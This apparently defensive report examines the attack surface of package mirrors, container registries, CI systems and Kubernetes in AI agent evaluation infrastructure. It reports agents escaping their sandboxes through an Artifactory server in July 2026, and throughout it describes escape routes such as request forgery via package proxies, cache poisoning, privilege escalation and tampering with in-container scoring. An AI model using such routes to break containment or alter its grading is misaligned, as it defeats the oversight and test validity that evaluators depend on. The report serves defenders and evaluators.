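# Attack surface of the ordinary software stack inside AI evaluation infrastructure

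## The software around an AI evaluation and what it is trusted to do

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the tester controls. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that have tools, such as a command line, and work on a task over many steps. The evaluation environment is the machines, network and software needed to run such a test, including the software that moves files and starts programs. Very little of this software is specific to AI. Banking apps and online shops run on the same package servers and cluster managers.

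In an ordinary company, employees use these tools, and the security team worries about attackers who have to break in from outside. An agent under test starts inside, with a working command line and often a valid login to at least one of the services around it. Sometimes it is also explicitly instructed to find and exploit software flaws, because the evaluators want to measure that skill. It may therefore attack the tools that serve it.

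The usual precaution against untrusted code is a sandbox, a restricted space that the code should not be able to leave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains open-source software for building sandboxes. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* called sandboxes a critical part of agent evaluation and warned that more advanced agents might find and exploit flaws in them. Containment also depends on the services outside the sandbox that answer the agent's requests, because an agent that can misuse one of these services may be able to use it to do things it cannot do directly.

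### Four kinds of tool

An artifact repository is a server that stores software packages. When a user requests a package the server doesn't have, the server usually downloads it from the public internet, keeps a copy and sends it to the user. A server used this way is also called a package proxy or package mirror.

A container registry does the same job for images, the bundles of files from which a machine starts containers. A container is a packaged process that has its own files and network settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the host. Some products, such as JFrog's Artifactory, do both jobs.

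A continuous integration (CI) system automatically builds, tests and releases code whenever someone changes it, using machines called runners. An orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, starts containers across many machines, chooses which machine each one runs on and connects the containers to each other.

### One run, from start to score

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, publishes documentation for its evaluation platform, Hawk. METR's *Architecture* describes Hawk in enough detail to trace a run through every service it uses. Hawk runs evaluations written in Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, so much of what follows also applies to other Inspect users.

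Before anyone starts a run, a CI system builds the image. METR builds its protected task images with GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted CI service. The CI job proves its identity with a token from GitHub, gets a login for the registry from a small credential service called the token broker, and pushes the finished image to the registry. While it runs, the job can read the task's source code and write to the registry from which later runs take their images.

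A researcher then triggers the run by submitting a configuration file that lists tasks, agents and models. METR's *Running Evaluations* requires the file to declare every model that the evaluation may call, including the models that grade or monitor the agent. An API server checks the researcher's login and the file, then asks Kubernetes to create the job. Here the important credential belongs to the API server, which has the right to start work on the cluster. (In other organisations a CI system may send the request itself, for example when a new version of a model is ready. It then needs that right too.)

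Kubernetes sets up a separate namespace for the job, a walled-off section of the cluster's records. It stores the run's secrets there, including API keys and any secrets the researcher supplied, and creates an account tied to a role in the cloud provider's system. Then it starts the program that conducts the evaluation. METR calls this program the runner, but this report calls it the harness because CI systems use "runner" for something else. The harness is trusted. It calls the model, creates the sandboxes and collects the results, and its egress (outbound network traffic) is open. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the harness reaches the model through an internal proxy with a short-lived token and never holds the model provider's own key.

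Next, a machine in the cluster pulls the image for the sandbox, using a login that the token broker issues for each run and that covers exactly the protected repositories its sandboxes use. The machine runs whatever the registry returns. AISI's *Sandboxing* points out that a tag, the human-readable label on an image, can refer to a different image after its publisher releases an update. A digest always identifies the same image because it is a fingerprint of the contents. If a configuration names only the tag, anyone who can change what the registry returns for that tag can change the test.

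The orchestrator now starts the container in which the agent's commands will run. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers of the same task. It holds no model key. METR also sensibly blocks the internal addresses from which cloud machines collect their credentials, since those credentials can give broad access. At the platform's standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and sandboxes share machines. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. The stricter level puts a boundary between the agent and the shared kernel, either a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel).

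Taking over a kernel from inside a container is an example of privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains more rights than it was given. The term also covers smaller steps, such as turning a read-only account on a server into an administrator's account.

The agent then works in a loop in which the model proposes a command, the harness sends it into the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes it as a security feature that every command comes from outside the sandbox. But AISI also says that agents might one day use the output they send back to attack Inspect's own code. By contrast, in the design that NVIDIA documents for its evaluation software, agents run inside the sandbox and need a network path to the model server, so the sandbox cannot be fully offline even when the task needs no network.

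One common way to let an agent install packages is to allow requests to a few public hosts. In Hawk, the evaluator can name these hosts, such as those of the Python package index, and at the strict level a proxy outside the sandbox normally forwards requests only to them. For hosts on the basic list, the proxy accepts only methods meant for reading, with at most one byte of content. METR concedes that this doesn't limit what an agent could write into the address of a request, so even a read can carry some data out.

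The other way is an artifact repository inside the evaluator's own network. The agent's installer sends its request there, usually with a login. The repository looks in its own store and, if the package is missing, fetches it from a public registry. The repository therefore has internet access that the sandbox lacks, and it may also hold passwords for the outside registries it uses. The main concern is server-side request forgery, in which a user makes a server send requests that the user could not send directly. On an office network, such a flaw is mostly a way to reach internal machines, but in a sealed sandbox it could also give the agent a way to reach the internet. A firewall may not help much, because the repository routinely fetches packages from the internet and one more outgoing request looks normal unless the rules name every permitted destination.

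Grading is the last step. AISI describes an Inspect evaluation as a dataset, a solver that produces the output and a scorer that judges it. The scorer may compare text or ask another model, but for agent tasks it often has to run commands in the sandbox to check what the agent did. According to METR's *Vivaria architecture*, the organisation's earlier platform runs the scoring function inside the task's container. This is convenient, but an agent with full control of the container might be able to alter what the scoring function finds there. Hawk lets a task keep its hidden tests in a second container with no network. The harness still reaches that container through the Kubernetes API, which network rules on the sandbox do not affect.

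The harness then writes the log to cloud storage, using short-lived credentials that work only for this evaluation's folder. When the file arrives, it triggers a job that copies the score into a database.

| Tool | What evaluators trust it with | What a failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact repository | Fetching packages for machines that have no internet access, and serving them unaltered | Confinement above all. Also secrets, such as its passwords for outside registries, and the validity of the score if answers to the test come in through it |
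| Container registry | Returning the right image for a given name | Validity, since a substituted image changes the test. Confinement too, if the substitute runs with more rights than the agent has |
| CI system | Building images from source, and holding the logins that publish them | Secrets, and through them the validity of every run that uses a tampered image |
| Orchestrator | Starting containers, applying network rules, storing each run's secrets | Confinement, secrets and validity together |

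The risk from each tool depends on the agent's position as well as the size of the loss, so the orchestrator is not necessarily the main concern, even though it looks that way from the table alone. In a run like the one above, the agent does not normally need to contact the orchestrator, which takes its instructions from the harness. The CI system finished its part earlier, and the host machine pulls the image. Only the package service takes requests directly from the agent as part of its normal work. A modest flaw there may therefore deserve more attention than a grave one in a service that the agent cannot contact. This ordering breaks down when one product does two jobs, such as a server that supplies packages to the agent and images to the cluster, because the agent then has a working connection to both functions.

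### Why evaluators keep these services reachable

Evaluators could cut the connection. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration has no network, and AISI documents an option for machines with no outside connection, where every image must be present before the run begins. (There is a trap here. An evaluator who supplies a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker's own default allows outbound internet access.)

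Many tasks don't work that way. AISI says it wants to measure how well agents use arbitrary systems and services over a long task, and that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need. It built its toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some ran Python code safely but gave the agent no internet access or file system. A sealed environment can also distort the measurement. If an agent fails because it could not install a common library, the low score is weak evidence of its ability, and in a test of dangerous capabilities a falsely low score is worse than a falsely high one.

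In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI described how it had previously struck this balance. Its research environment gave each training or evaluation run its own isolated containers. The agent could use a command line, Python and a browser, and could install packages, while OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Settings varied by workload. Some runs were supposed to have no internet or tools, and others needed limited browsing or packages.

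The containers fetched packages from internal mirrors, including an Artifactory server that OpenAI hosted itself, instead of contacting public registries directly. OpenAI says it did this to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same shared credential. Some workloads could also read web content through a central cache, WebCache, which applied OpenAI's rules about what they could fetch.

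This design was reasonable against the dangers it was built for, which OpenAI lists as uncontrolled outbound traffic, visits to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into which model did what on the network. A mirror helps with the first two because traffic that once went to many outside hosts now goes to one inside. The shared login reduces visibility, since a server can't tell runs apart by account if they all use the same one. The list omits an attack on the mirror itself, and the agents got out through this artifact repository in July 2026. A mirror replaces the sandbox's direct internet connection with a connection to a server that has one, so whether the sandbox stays sealed depends on the quality of that server's code.

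### How a flaw gets a number, a score and a place in the catalogue

Much of the public evidence about that code consists of vulnerability records, and it helps to know who writes them and on what grounds.

A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the scheme as a voluntary, international effort. When someone finds a flaw, a numbering authority assigns it an identifier. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that a numbering authority can be a software vendor, an open-source project, a research group, or a company that runs rewards for reported bugs. If the software's maker has no such authority, MITRE, the nonprofit that operates the programme, typically assigns the identifier.

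The record starts as "reserved", meaning the number exists but its details are not public. It becomes "published" once the authority adds a description and at least one public reference. If the entry turns out to be a mistake, it stays on the list, marked "rejected".

A server with no open CVEs may still have serious flaws. Some may be zero-days, which are unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits them and so have no published record at that point. Because the CVE scheme catalogues flaws in products, it will not normally include an evaluator's own mistakes, such as using the same password on too many machines, however useful those mistakes would be to an agent.

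The CVSS score is a number from 0 to 10 for a flaw's severity. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard. The score comes from a fixed questionnaire that the software's maker, the numbering authority or an analyst at a public database fills in, and two of them can reach different scores for the same flaw. In version 3.1, which many records still use, one group of answers describes how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs beforehand (PR) and whether some other user has to take part (UI). Another group describes the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a fixed numerical value. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is:

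- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if there is no impact)

A flaw scores 9.8, which counts as critical, if an attacker can easily exploit it over the network without a login or another user's help and it does the greatest damage on all three counts. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's login, the value for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, which counts as high. If the attacker needs an administrator's login, the score is 7.2.

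That discount makes much less sense for an evaluator who has given the agent a login to install packages than for a company whose attackers must first steal one. For the evaluator, the 8.8 is really a 9.8. CVSS allows an organisation to rescore a flaw for its own circumstances, but people usually quote and sort by the general score. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, uses more detailed criteria and a different calculation, but still gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs a login.

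CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue records which flaws attackers have used, information that neither a CVE nor a CVSS score provides. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. CISA does not consider how easy the flaw is to exploit. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw, security research and published demonstrations that an attack works do not count.

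A KEV entry is good evidence that a flaw matters in practice, but the absence of one is weak evidence of anything, especially where agents are concerned. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established the catalogue, requires evidence that "a threat actor" is using the exploit against public or private organisations. An agent that breaks into a package server during its own evaluation may not qualify. The server's owner didn't authorise the attack, but did start the agent and may well treat the incident as research. If the evaluator never reports it, CISA has no evidence to assess.

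## What published threat models assume about the code inside

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, where they would start and what they would want. Security teams use one to decide which protections are worth adding. Standards bodies and software makers publish general threat models, and evaluators who install an artifact repository or a Kubernetes cluster mostly inherit the assumptions in those models, even if they have not read them.

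For AI evaluations, it helps to distinguish three adversaries. An outsider has no access and must find a way in, perhaps by stealing a password. A malicious contributor gets bad code into a system that will run it, either directly or through a dependency (a third-party package the software needs). A hostile workload is a program that already runs on the defender's machines and attacks whatever surrounds it. The last two overlap, because a malicious contributor's code becomes a hostile workload once it runs. But advice about outsiders and contributors mostly covers how they get in, so it is little help with an agent that the evaluator started on purpose.

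### Guidance for build pipelines

The attackers in NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) are people. NIST, the US standards agency, names outsiders who want privileged access, such as foreign states, criminals and activists, and insiders such as disgruntled employees. It adds careless engineers, who can do harm without meaning to. (A footnote to NIST's model of the supply chain does allow for non-human actors, but the example is a build orchestrator.)

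The insider is the closest match to an agent, since insiders often attack using access they legitimately hold. NIST's definition of an attack fits less well, because it requires a malicious party who tampers with part of the supply chain in order to compromise the software's later users. NIST uses intent to distinguish attacks from defects. An agent that breaks into a package server to get a file from the internet isn't trying to compromise the people who later install packages from that server, and it's not obvious that it intends to harm anyone.

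The choice of attacker determines which parts of a system count as protection. To guard against tampered packages, NIST suggests caching or curating them, which is what an artifact repository does. That is good advice against a malicious dependency, but an agent could use the same repository to escape. NIST also recommends individual, unshared accounts on developer systems. OpenAI's shared Artifactory login would have violated that recommendation if anyone had applied it to agents.

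*Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), from the US agencies NSA and CISA, describes similar attackers. It covers "malicious cyber actors" who find CI systems attractive, and its examples include stolen developer logins and compromised software libraries.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, gets closer to the agent's position in its Top 10 for CI/CD. Its fourth entry is poisoned pipeline execution. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* explains that the attacker can change files in the system that stores the source code but has no access to the build environment. This attacker, a malicious contributor, edits the build instructions, and the CI system carries them out. OWASP's fifth entry, on weak access controls for pipelines, covers how far the attacker's code can get with the job's permissions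 once it is running on a build machine. An evaluator could apply this entry to an agent almost unchanged.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between the programmer and the user. In version 1.0, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* listed attacks on source code, including unauthorised changes by insiders, but the specification did not protect against them. The current version, 1.2, has a separate track for source code. The most relevant threat here is an attacker starting a malicious build to alter someone else's harmless build on the same platform. At SLSA's third build level, the platform must prevent builds from influencing each other, including through anything an earlier build leaves behind.

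SLSA explicitly covers a hostile workload, but only to protect the integrity of the finished software. A build with full internet access can satisfy its isolation requirement, because building software normally involves downloading things. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard and still leave an agent with a network route out of the sandbox.

The makers of these tools are often blunter than the standards bodies. GitHub advises customers to use self-hosted runners (build machines the customer operates) only with private repositories. With a public repository, a stranger can propose a change whose code runs on the customer's machine and may compromise it for later jobs. Jenkins, an open-source CI system, has a controller that schedules builds and stores configuration and passwords. The Jenkins project warns against running builds on the controller because they would have the same access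 to its files as Jenkins does.

The Kubernetes project also warns that kubelets, the programs that start and manage containers on each machine in a cluster, accept requests without a login by default. It says production clusters should require one. Many installers change the default. An agent may already be on the same network as the kubelets.

### Guidance for containers and clusters

The literature on containers has long taken hostile workloads more seriously. *Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), published as NIST SP 800-190, considers two types of risk: that somebody compromises an image or a container, and that somebody misuses a container to attack other containers, the host machine or other hosts. It notes that containers can often reach each other and the host over the network by default, so an attacker who controls one container can scan the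 rest for weaknesses. It also recommends limits on outgoing traffic. The guide is the oldest of these documents and probably the one that best describes an agent's position.

Its typical scenario still differs somewhat from an evaluation. A company runs a legitimate application in a container, and an attacker takes over the application and makes the container hostile. The defender has at least a chance of preventing the takeover. In an evaluation, the agent has command-line access from the start, so there is no takeover to prevent.

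Kubernetes treats this problem as multi-tenancy, which means several parties sharing a cluster. It uses "tenant" for both a team inside a company and a software vendor's customer. The two call for different levels of suspicion, because colleagues may crash each other's programs by accident, while customers may attack each other. The project recommends stronger isolation than ordinary containers give where customers can upload and run their own code. An agent under test belongs to the organisation, like a colleague, but deserves at least as much suspicion as an unknown customer, so it doesn't exactly fit either category. An evaluator who thinks of each research team as the tenant, and of the agents as that team's software, will choose isolation that is too weak.

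Google Cloud says Kubernetes cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants and suggests, for example, keeping untrusted outside code off machines that process sensitive information. Elsewhere, it says containers "were not designed to provide a strong security boundary" and describes untrusted code as a spectrum, from known malware that an engineer is studying to a third-party tool that nobody has audited. Most agents in most evaluations are closer to the unaudited tool, but an agent instructed to find and exploit flaws may be closer to the malware. Evaluators often run both kinds of agent on the same platform.

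More recent product documentation mentions AI directly. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* warns that code from a language model could interfere with other applications or the underlying machine if it runs directly in a cluster.

MITRE's ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use, sorted by the attacker's immediate goal. For containers, it lists 38 entries under ten goals (a technique can appear under more than one). Only three come under initial access. The other 35 concern goals such as running code, gaining privileges and stealing credentials. *Escape to Host*, for example, begins with an adversary who is already inside a container. The adversary might exploit a software flaw, or the container might already have access to the program that manages all the containers on the machine. After the escape, the adversary can go on to other containers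 or set up a channel for outside control.

That makes ATT&CK a good fit for an agent inside a container, except that the containers list has no heading for exfiltration (getting data out) or command and control (communicating with a compromised machine from outside). MITRE's broader list for company networks has both. The omission is reasonable if the attacker came in from the internet and so already has a connection, but it leaves out what evaluators may care about most. An agent that used a package server to reach the internet without leaving its container would be hard to place on this list.

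### How an agent differs from the attackers in the documents

| Adversary | Starting access | Attempts in parallel | What lasts between attempts | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | Many, until alarms or blocks stop them | Notes, tools and stolen passwords, sometimes for years | Money, espionage or sabotage |
| Malicious contributor or dependency | A route by which code enters the system | Few if a person reviews each change, many if the attacker publishes packages with misleading names | The code itself, until someone removes it | Tampering with software or stealing secrets |
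| Ordinary hostile workload | A program running on the defender's machine | Usually a few footholds | Whatever it can leave on the machine | Free computing power or the neighbours' data |
| Agent under test | A command line, and often a login to nearby services | As many as the evaluator runs | Nothing in the sandbox, possibly something on shared services | Whatever the task rewards |

The agent's starting access includes information as well as logins. In April 2026 AISI described a test in which it gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a sandbox and told it to find out what it could about how and why it was there. At first the sandbox's only outside connections were to internal proxies for language models. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and in the certificates that secure connections. It also inferred the operator's full name, built up a detailed picture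 of part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The test shows that an agent can do much of an attacker's usual reconnaissance without leaving the sandbox, though it is not evidence that agents do so unprompted.

A small chance of breaking out adds up over many parallel runs. If each run independently has probability *p* of breaking out, the probability that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a chance of one in a thousand per run, a hundred runs give about 10% and a thousand runs give about 63%. Real runs are not independent. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so a thousand runs may amount to far fewer distinct attempts, and the true probability may be much lower. Even so, ten runs without a breakout are weak evidence that the next thousand will have none.

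An outsider who fails noisily also risks discovery. An agent in a test of hacking skill faces much less of that risk, because the evaluators expect scans and failed exploits and may not notice that some are aimed at the package server instead of the practice target.

In security, persistence usually means keeping access after a restart or a password change. This is harder for an agent under evaluation, because the evaluator normally destroys the sandbox after the run and the next run starts with no memory of it. But shared services, such as package repositories and caches, remain between runs, so if an agent can write to one, a later agent might find what it left.

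An agent's aim is harder to assess. An agent that wants to finish its task has no obvious reason to hide for months or sell what it finds, which makes it less dangerous than a spy with the same access. But the usual deterrents don't apply to it. Criminals weigh the cost of an attack and the risk of prison against the likely profit. An agent may try an attack because it is the next idea for raising its score, and may spend hours on a service that no criminal would have thought worth attacking.

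### Public build services already run hostile code

Public build services and cloud platforms have run strangers' code for well over a decade, including code from some criminals. GitLab, which hosts and builds code, started asking new free users for a payment card in 2021 because people were mining cryptocurrency on its build machines.

The objection is right about the host machine. GitHub gives each job on its hosted runners a fresh virtual machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists services that run untrusted user code among the product's main uses, and the product relies on the same sort of substitute kernel that METR uses at its strict level. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox that puts every AI coding agent in its own microVM. An evaluator who adopts any of these gets a boundary designed for untrusted code, and would be wrong to build one from scratch.

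The objection is much weaker for the network. A public build service normally lets its jobs use the internet, because builds need to download things. The provider wants to protect its other customers and its own systems, and to limit its electricity bill. The long record of running hostile code therefore mostly concerns keeping that code away from other customers, and is little evidence of whether anyone can keep a capable program offline while supplying it with packages. Host isolation doesn't automatically solve this problem. Even with its sandbox in place, Google Cloud tells customers who use one of its identity features to add a network rule that blocks the cluster's metadata address.

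The systems around the untrusted code also differ. A public build service has to treat customers' jobs as untrusted in every system they touch. An AI developer may start with a research cluster whose internal services were set up for employees, then give agents access to them too. Any company that sold build time to strangers and gave them a shared login like OpenAI's for Artifactory would expect misuse. OpenAI has revised its threat model since the July 2026 incident.

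So the objection identifies a standard that evaluators could copy, at least for the host, but doesn't establish that they have copied it. Customers have to choose Agent Sandbox or GKE Sandbox, and an ordinary cluster will run an agent in an ordinary container.

### How the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit classifies isolation

AISI's toolkit is one of the few public attempts to specify isolation requirements for AI evaluations. Its accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits what the model can do through its tools, for example by withholding some of them or disallowing code execution. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping the sandbox or compromising the machine that runs it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with external systems, including the internet.

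Separating these axes is useful because stronger isolation on one does not strengthen another. A microVM improves host isolation but does not change network isolation. A model that can only answer questions and cannot run code needs little host isolation. AISI supplies three plugins with the protocol. The Docker Compose plugin is for getting started with multi-container tests, the Kubernetes plugin is for larger and more complex environments, and the Proxmox plugin runs full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. At AISI, a senior official responsible for the work and a technical lead make the choice case by case.

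The weak spot is AISI's network axis, which describes the outside systems the model can interact with. An evaluator can therefore classify a sandbox as having access only to an internal package mirror, which sounds strict, without asking how well the mirror would withstand an attack. Docker counts a proxy for handling credentials as one of its five layers of isolation, whereas AISI's three axes have no separate place for credentials, so the evaluator has to remember to account for them.

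In August 2025, AISI said its main concern at the time was agents damaging infrastructure by accident. It was increasingly running tests of deliberate escape, and said it was still researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their own sandboxes. These priorities were sensible for 2025, but they shaped sandboxes that others also use. AISI says it helped METR, Apollo Research (another organisation that tests frontier models) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt them. In its June 2026 Engineering Playbook for whole evaluation platforms, AISI advises matching containment to the risk of the work, which is reasonable but hard to do without some estimate of that risk.

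### Coverage and likelihood

Threat models don't supply that estimate, but they can show whether somebody has considered a given kind of attack from a given starting point. Their coverage is decent. Anyone who set up an evaluation cluster after 2017 could have read that a container might attack its neighbours, its host and other machines on the network. Gaps are also informative, such as the lack of an exfiltration heading in MITRE's list for containers, because they show where evaluators have to work out the threats themselves.

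ATT&CK comes closest to providing evidence of how likely an attack is to happen or to work, because it is based on real-world observations, as datascience.ch's user guide *Containers Matrix* explains. An entry means that attackers have used the technique somewhere, but it doesn't show how often. MITRE lists seven techniques for persistence in containers and one for moving between systems, but these counts don't show that persistence is seven times as common. *Containers Matrix* also advises readers to concentrate on what is relevant to them rather than aim for complete coverage, so they need some idea of the likelihoods before they start.

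Souppaya and colleagues call flaws that allow an escape from a container relatively uncommon, though particularly dangerous. Their 2017 judgement was about human attackers and the flaws people had found by then, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate how often a language model with a command line and several hours will find such a flaw.

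## The vulnerability record of artifact repositories and container registries

Vulnerability records are better evidence than threat models of how weak this software is, because each entry describes a mistake found in real code. Artifactory is a good example because OpenAI's agents got out through it in July 2026, and its maker, JFrog, publishes a table of advisories that lists each flaw's severity, its type and usually the access an attacker would need.

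On 22 November 2026 the table listed 63 advisories. JFrog published the first 20 between December 2021 and January 2026. It published the other 43 in less than five weeks: 13 on 27 July 2026, 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August. Of those 43, it rated one Critical, 17 High, 23 Medium and two Low.

### Gaps in the table

The real number of flaws is higher. The table begins in December 2021, but GCVE's *CVE-2016-6501* (2016) records an Artifactory flaw from December 2016, and *Artifactory JFrog Artifactory*, on the vulnerability-tracking site stack.watch, lists 14 from 2018 to 2020. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* also lists three flaws in Artifactory's own code that the company rated Critical but that never got a CVE. One let an unauthorised user send requests that ran under someone else's identity, and another gave users data meant only for administrators.

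The record is also incomplete for recent months. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, an update on 26 October 2026 fixed several high-severity problems, and JFrog is withholding the details, including CVE numbers, to protect customers who have not upgraded. That is reasonable, but it means the absence of entries after 28 August is not evidence that the software had no flaws.

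Versions 7.104 and older appear on neither the affected list nor the fixed list in the advisory for the Critical flaw of 28 August (Bissett, 2026, *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*). JFrog supports each version for only 18 months. An evaluator who still runs an older one can't tell from the advisory whether the server is vulnerable.

Trackers also disagree on the total number of CVEs. AKAOMA's *jfrog CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counts 66 for JFrog, cve.yack.one's *Jfrog* counts 70, and stack.watch's yearly figures for Artifactory add up to 76. Comparing two products by CVE count therefore requires, at a minimum, taking both counts from the same tracker.

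### Who could exploit these flaws

JFrog usually states what access an attacker needs. Where it doesn't, the CVSS score is a fair guide.

| Access needed | December 2021 to January 2026 | July and August 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Ordinary login | 6 | 31 | 37 |
| High privilege or a special credential | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 43 | 63 |

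An ordinary login was enough to exploit 30% of the older flaws and 72% of the newer ones. Much of the searching in 2026 seems to have started from the position of a logged-in user, which mostly turns up flaws that such a user can exploit. The software itself probably didn't change enough to explain the difference.

An agent under evaluation usually has fewer rights than an employee and can do little more than read packages. According to their published descriptions, an agent with those rights could have exploited 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). This figure includes flaws that needed no login, because the agent can already reach the server over the network. For another seven, the descriptions don't make clear whether read access would have been enough. If it would have been for all seven, the share rises to 65%. Of the remaining 22, 16 required rights or credentials that an agent shouldn't have,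 and six required a person to open a link, a web page or an email.

For the 2026 advisories alone, the share is 27 of 43, or 63%, rising to 77% with the unclear cases.

These figures depend on rather vague wording. JFrog often writes "a low-privileged user" without naming the permissions, or adds "under specific conditions" without giving them, so a few flaws that appear to need only read access may have required permission to upload. There are errors in the other direction as well. CVE-2026-66381 is among the 16 because it required permission to write to the server's cache of outside packages, but an agent that can make the server fetch and store a new package may well have that permission.

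The share also doesn't measure how much damage the vulnerabilities could do. Seven of the 27 only revealed details of packages or repositories that the user shouldn't have seen, which most evaluators could tolerate. But two of the 27 could give a user administrator rights over the whole server, and four let a user send requests from it.

### The same kinds of flaw, years earlier

| Kind of weakness | December 2021 to January 2026 | July and August 2026 |
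|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong permission checks | 4 | 18 |
| Faulty handling of logins, tokens or signatures | 3 | 8 |
| Server-side request forgery | 0 | 6 |
| Writing or reading files outside the intended place | 1 | 4 |
| Exposure of secrets or settings | 3 | 3 |
| Cache poisoning | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 1 | 2 |
| Tricks that work through a person's browser or email | 6 | 0 |
| Database injection | 1 | 0 |

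Most of the flaws JFrog disclosed in 2026 had precedents. For example, in May 2024 it published CVE-2024-4142, a Critical flaw that could let low-privileged users gain administrative access. In July 2026 it published CVE-2026-65616, which let non-administrators obtain an administrator's token.

Cache poisoning means getting a server to store false content, which it then serves to other users. CVE-2024-6915, from August 2024, was a Critical flaw of this kind. Lutra Security's *Potential cache poisoning in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) describes another, with a severity score of 8.8, that a low-privileged user could exploit. The 2026 flaw is particularly relevant to evaluators because a poisoned cache outlasts the sandbox and could change what later agents install.

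Unsafe deserialization happens when a program rebuilds an object from data it should not trust, which can let the sender of that data run code. Two such flaws, CVE-2022-0573 from May 2022 and CVE-2026-65617 from July 2026, each required only low privileges and scored 8.8.

In January 2026, evaluators could already see from JFrog's table that an ordinary login had been enough, more than once, to gain control of an Artifactory server. That alone was a good reason not to treat the server as a barrier between an agent and the internet.

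The exception is request forgery, which matters most for confinement. None of the 20 older advisories describes it, so an evaluator who used the table as a checklist would have missed it. Anyone might still have thought of it without the table by considering that these servers fetch things from the internet at a user's request.

Five of the six request-forgery advisories of 2026 each concern a different type of repository: Terraform, Ansible, Cargo, CocoaPods and version control. The permission flaws are similarly spread, with separate advisories for Composer, NuGet, Puppet and container-image metadata. Artifactory supports dozens of package formats, and each has its own rules for finding and fetching files, so programmers can make the same mistake once per format. Each additional format on an evaluator's server can therefore add exposure. Agents that need only Python packages have no use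 for a Cargo repository, and exploiting the flaw in Cargo support required permission to read one.

### Why a Medium rating can mislead

Four of the request-forgery flaws appeared on 27 July 2026, and JFrog rated all four Medium. NVD's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one that let any logged-in user, or anyone where the repository allowed anonymous access, make Artifactory send web requests to arbitrary destinations and return the response. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers the Cargo flaw, and both flaws scored 6.5.

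Medium is far too low a severity rating where the package proxy is all that separates a sandbox from the internet, though it is defensible for an ordinary company, whose employees already have internet access.

The arithmetic shows where the score comes from. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), from Croatia's national response team, the attack works over the network, is easy, and needs an ordinary login but no other user's help. The damage to confidentiality is high, and there is none to integrity or availability. In the version 3.1 formula, that gives:

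- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84
- Score = 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5

The score is lower because the flaw is rated "none" for both integrity and availability. Those ratings are correct, because the flaw neither alters the server's data nor stops the server from working. But the evaluator has lost confinement, which CVSS 3.1 has no metric for.

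An evaluator can partly correct for this with environmental metrics, the part of CVSS meant for local rescoring. They let an organisation change any of the original answers and state how important confidentiality, integrity and availability are to it. "High" importance multiplies the matching damage value by 1.5, and "low" halves it. Here is what happens to the 6.5 if an evaluator makes three changes, one after another:

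| Change | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (the published score) | 6.5 | Medium |
| Privileges needed become "none", because the agent already has a login | 7.5 | High |
| Scope becomes "changed", because the harm falls outside the server | 8.6 | High |
| Confidentiality becomes highly important, because requests could bring in the test's answers or carry secrets out | 10.0 | Critical |

(Scope records whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component. If it does, CVSS uses a slightly different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08.)

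An evaluator whose agents already have open internet access could reasonably score the same flaw at 5.7 instead, assuming it needs no privileges, its scope is unchanged and confidentiality has low importance.

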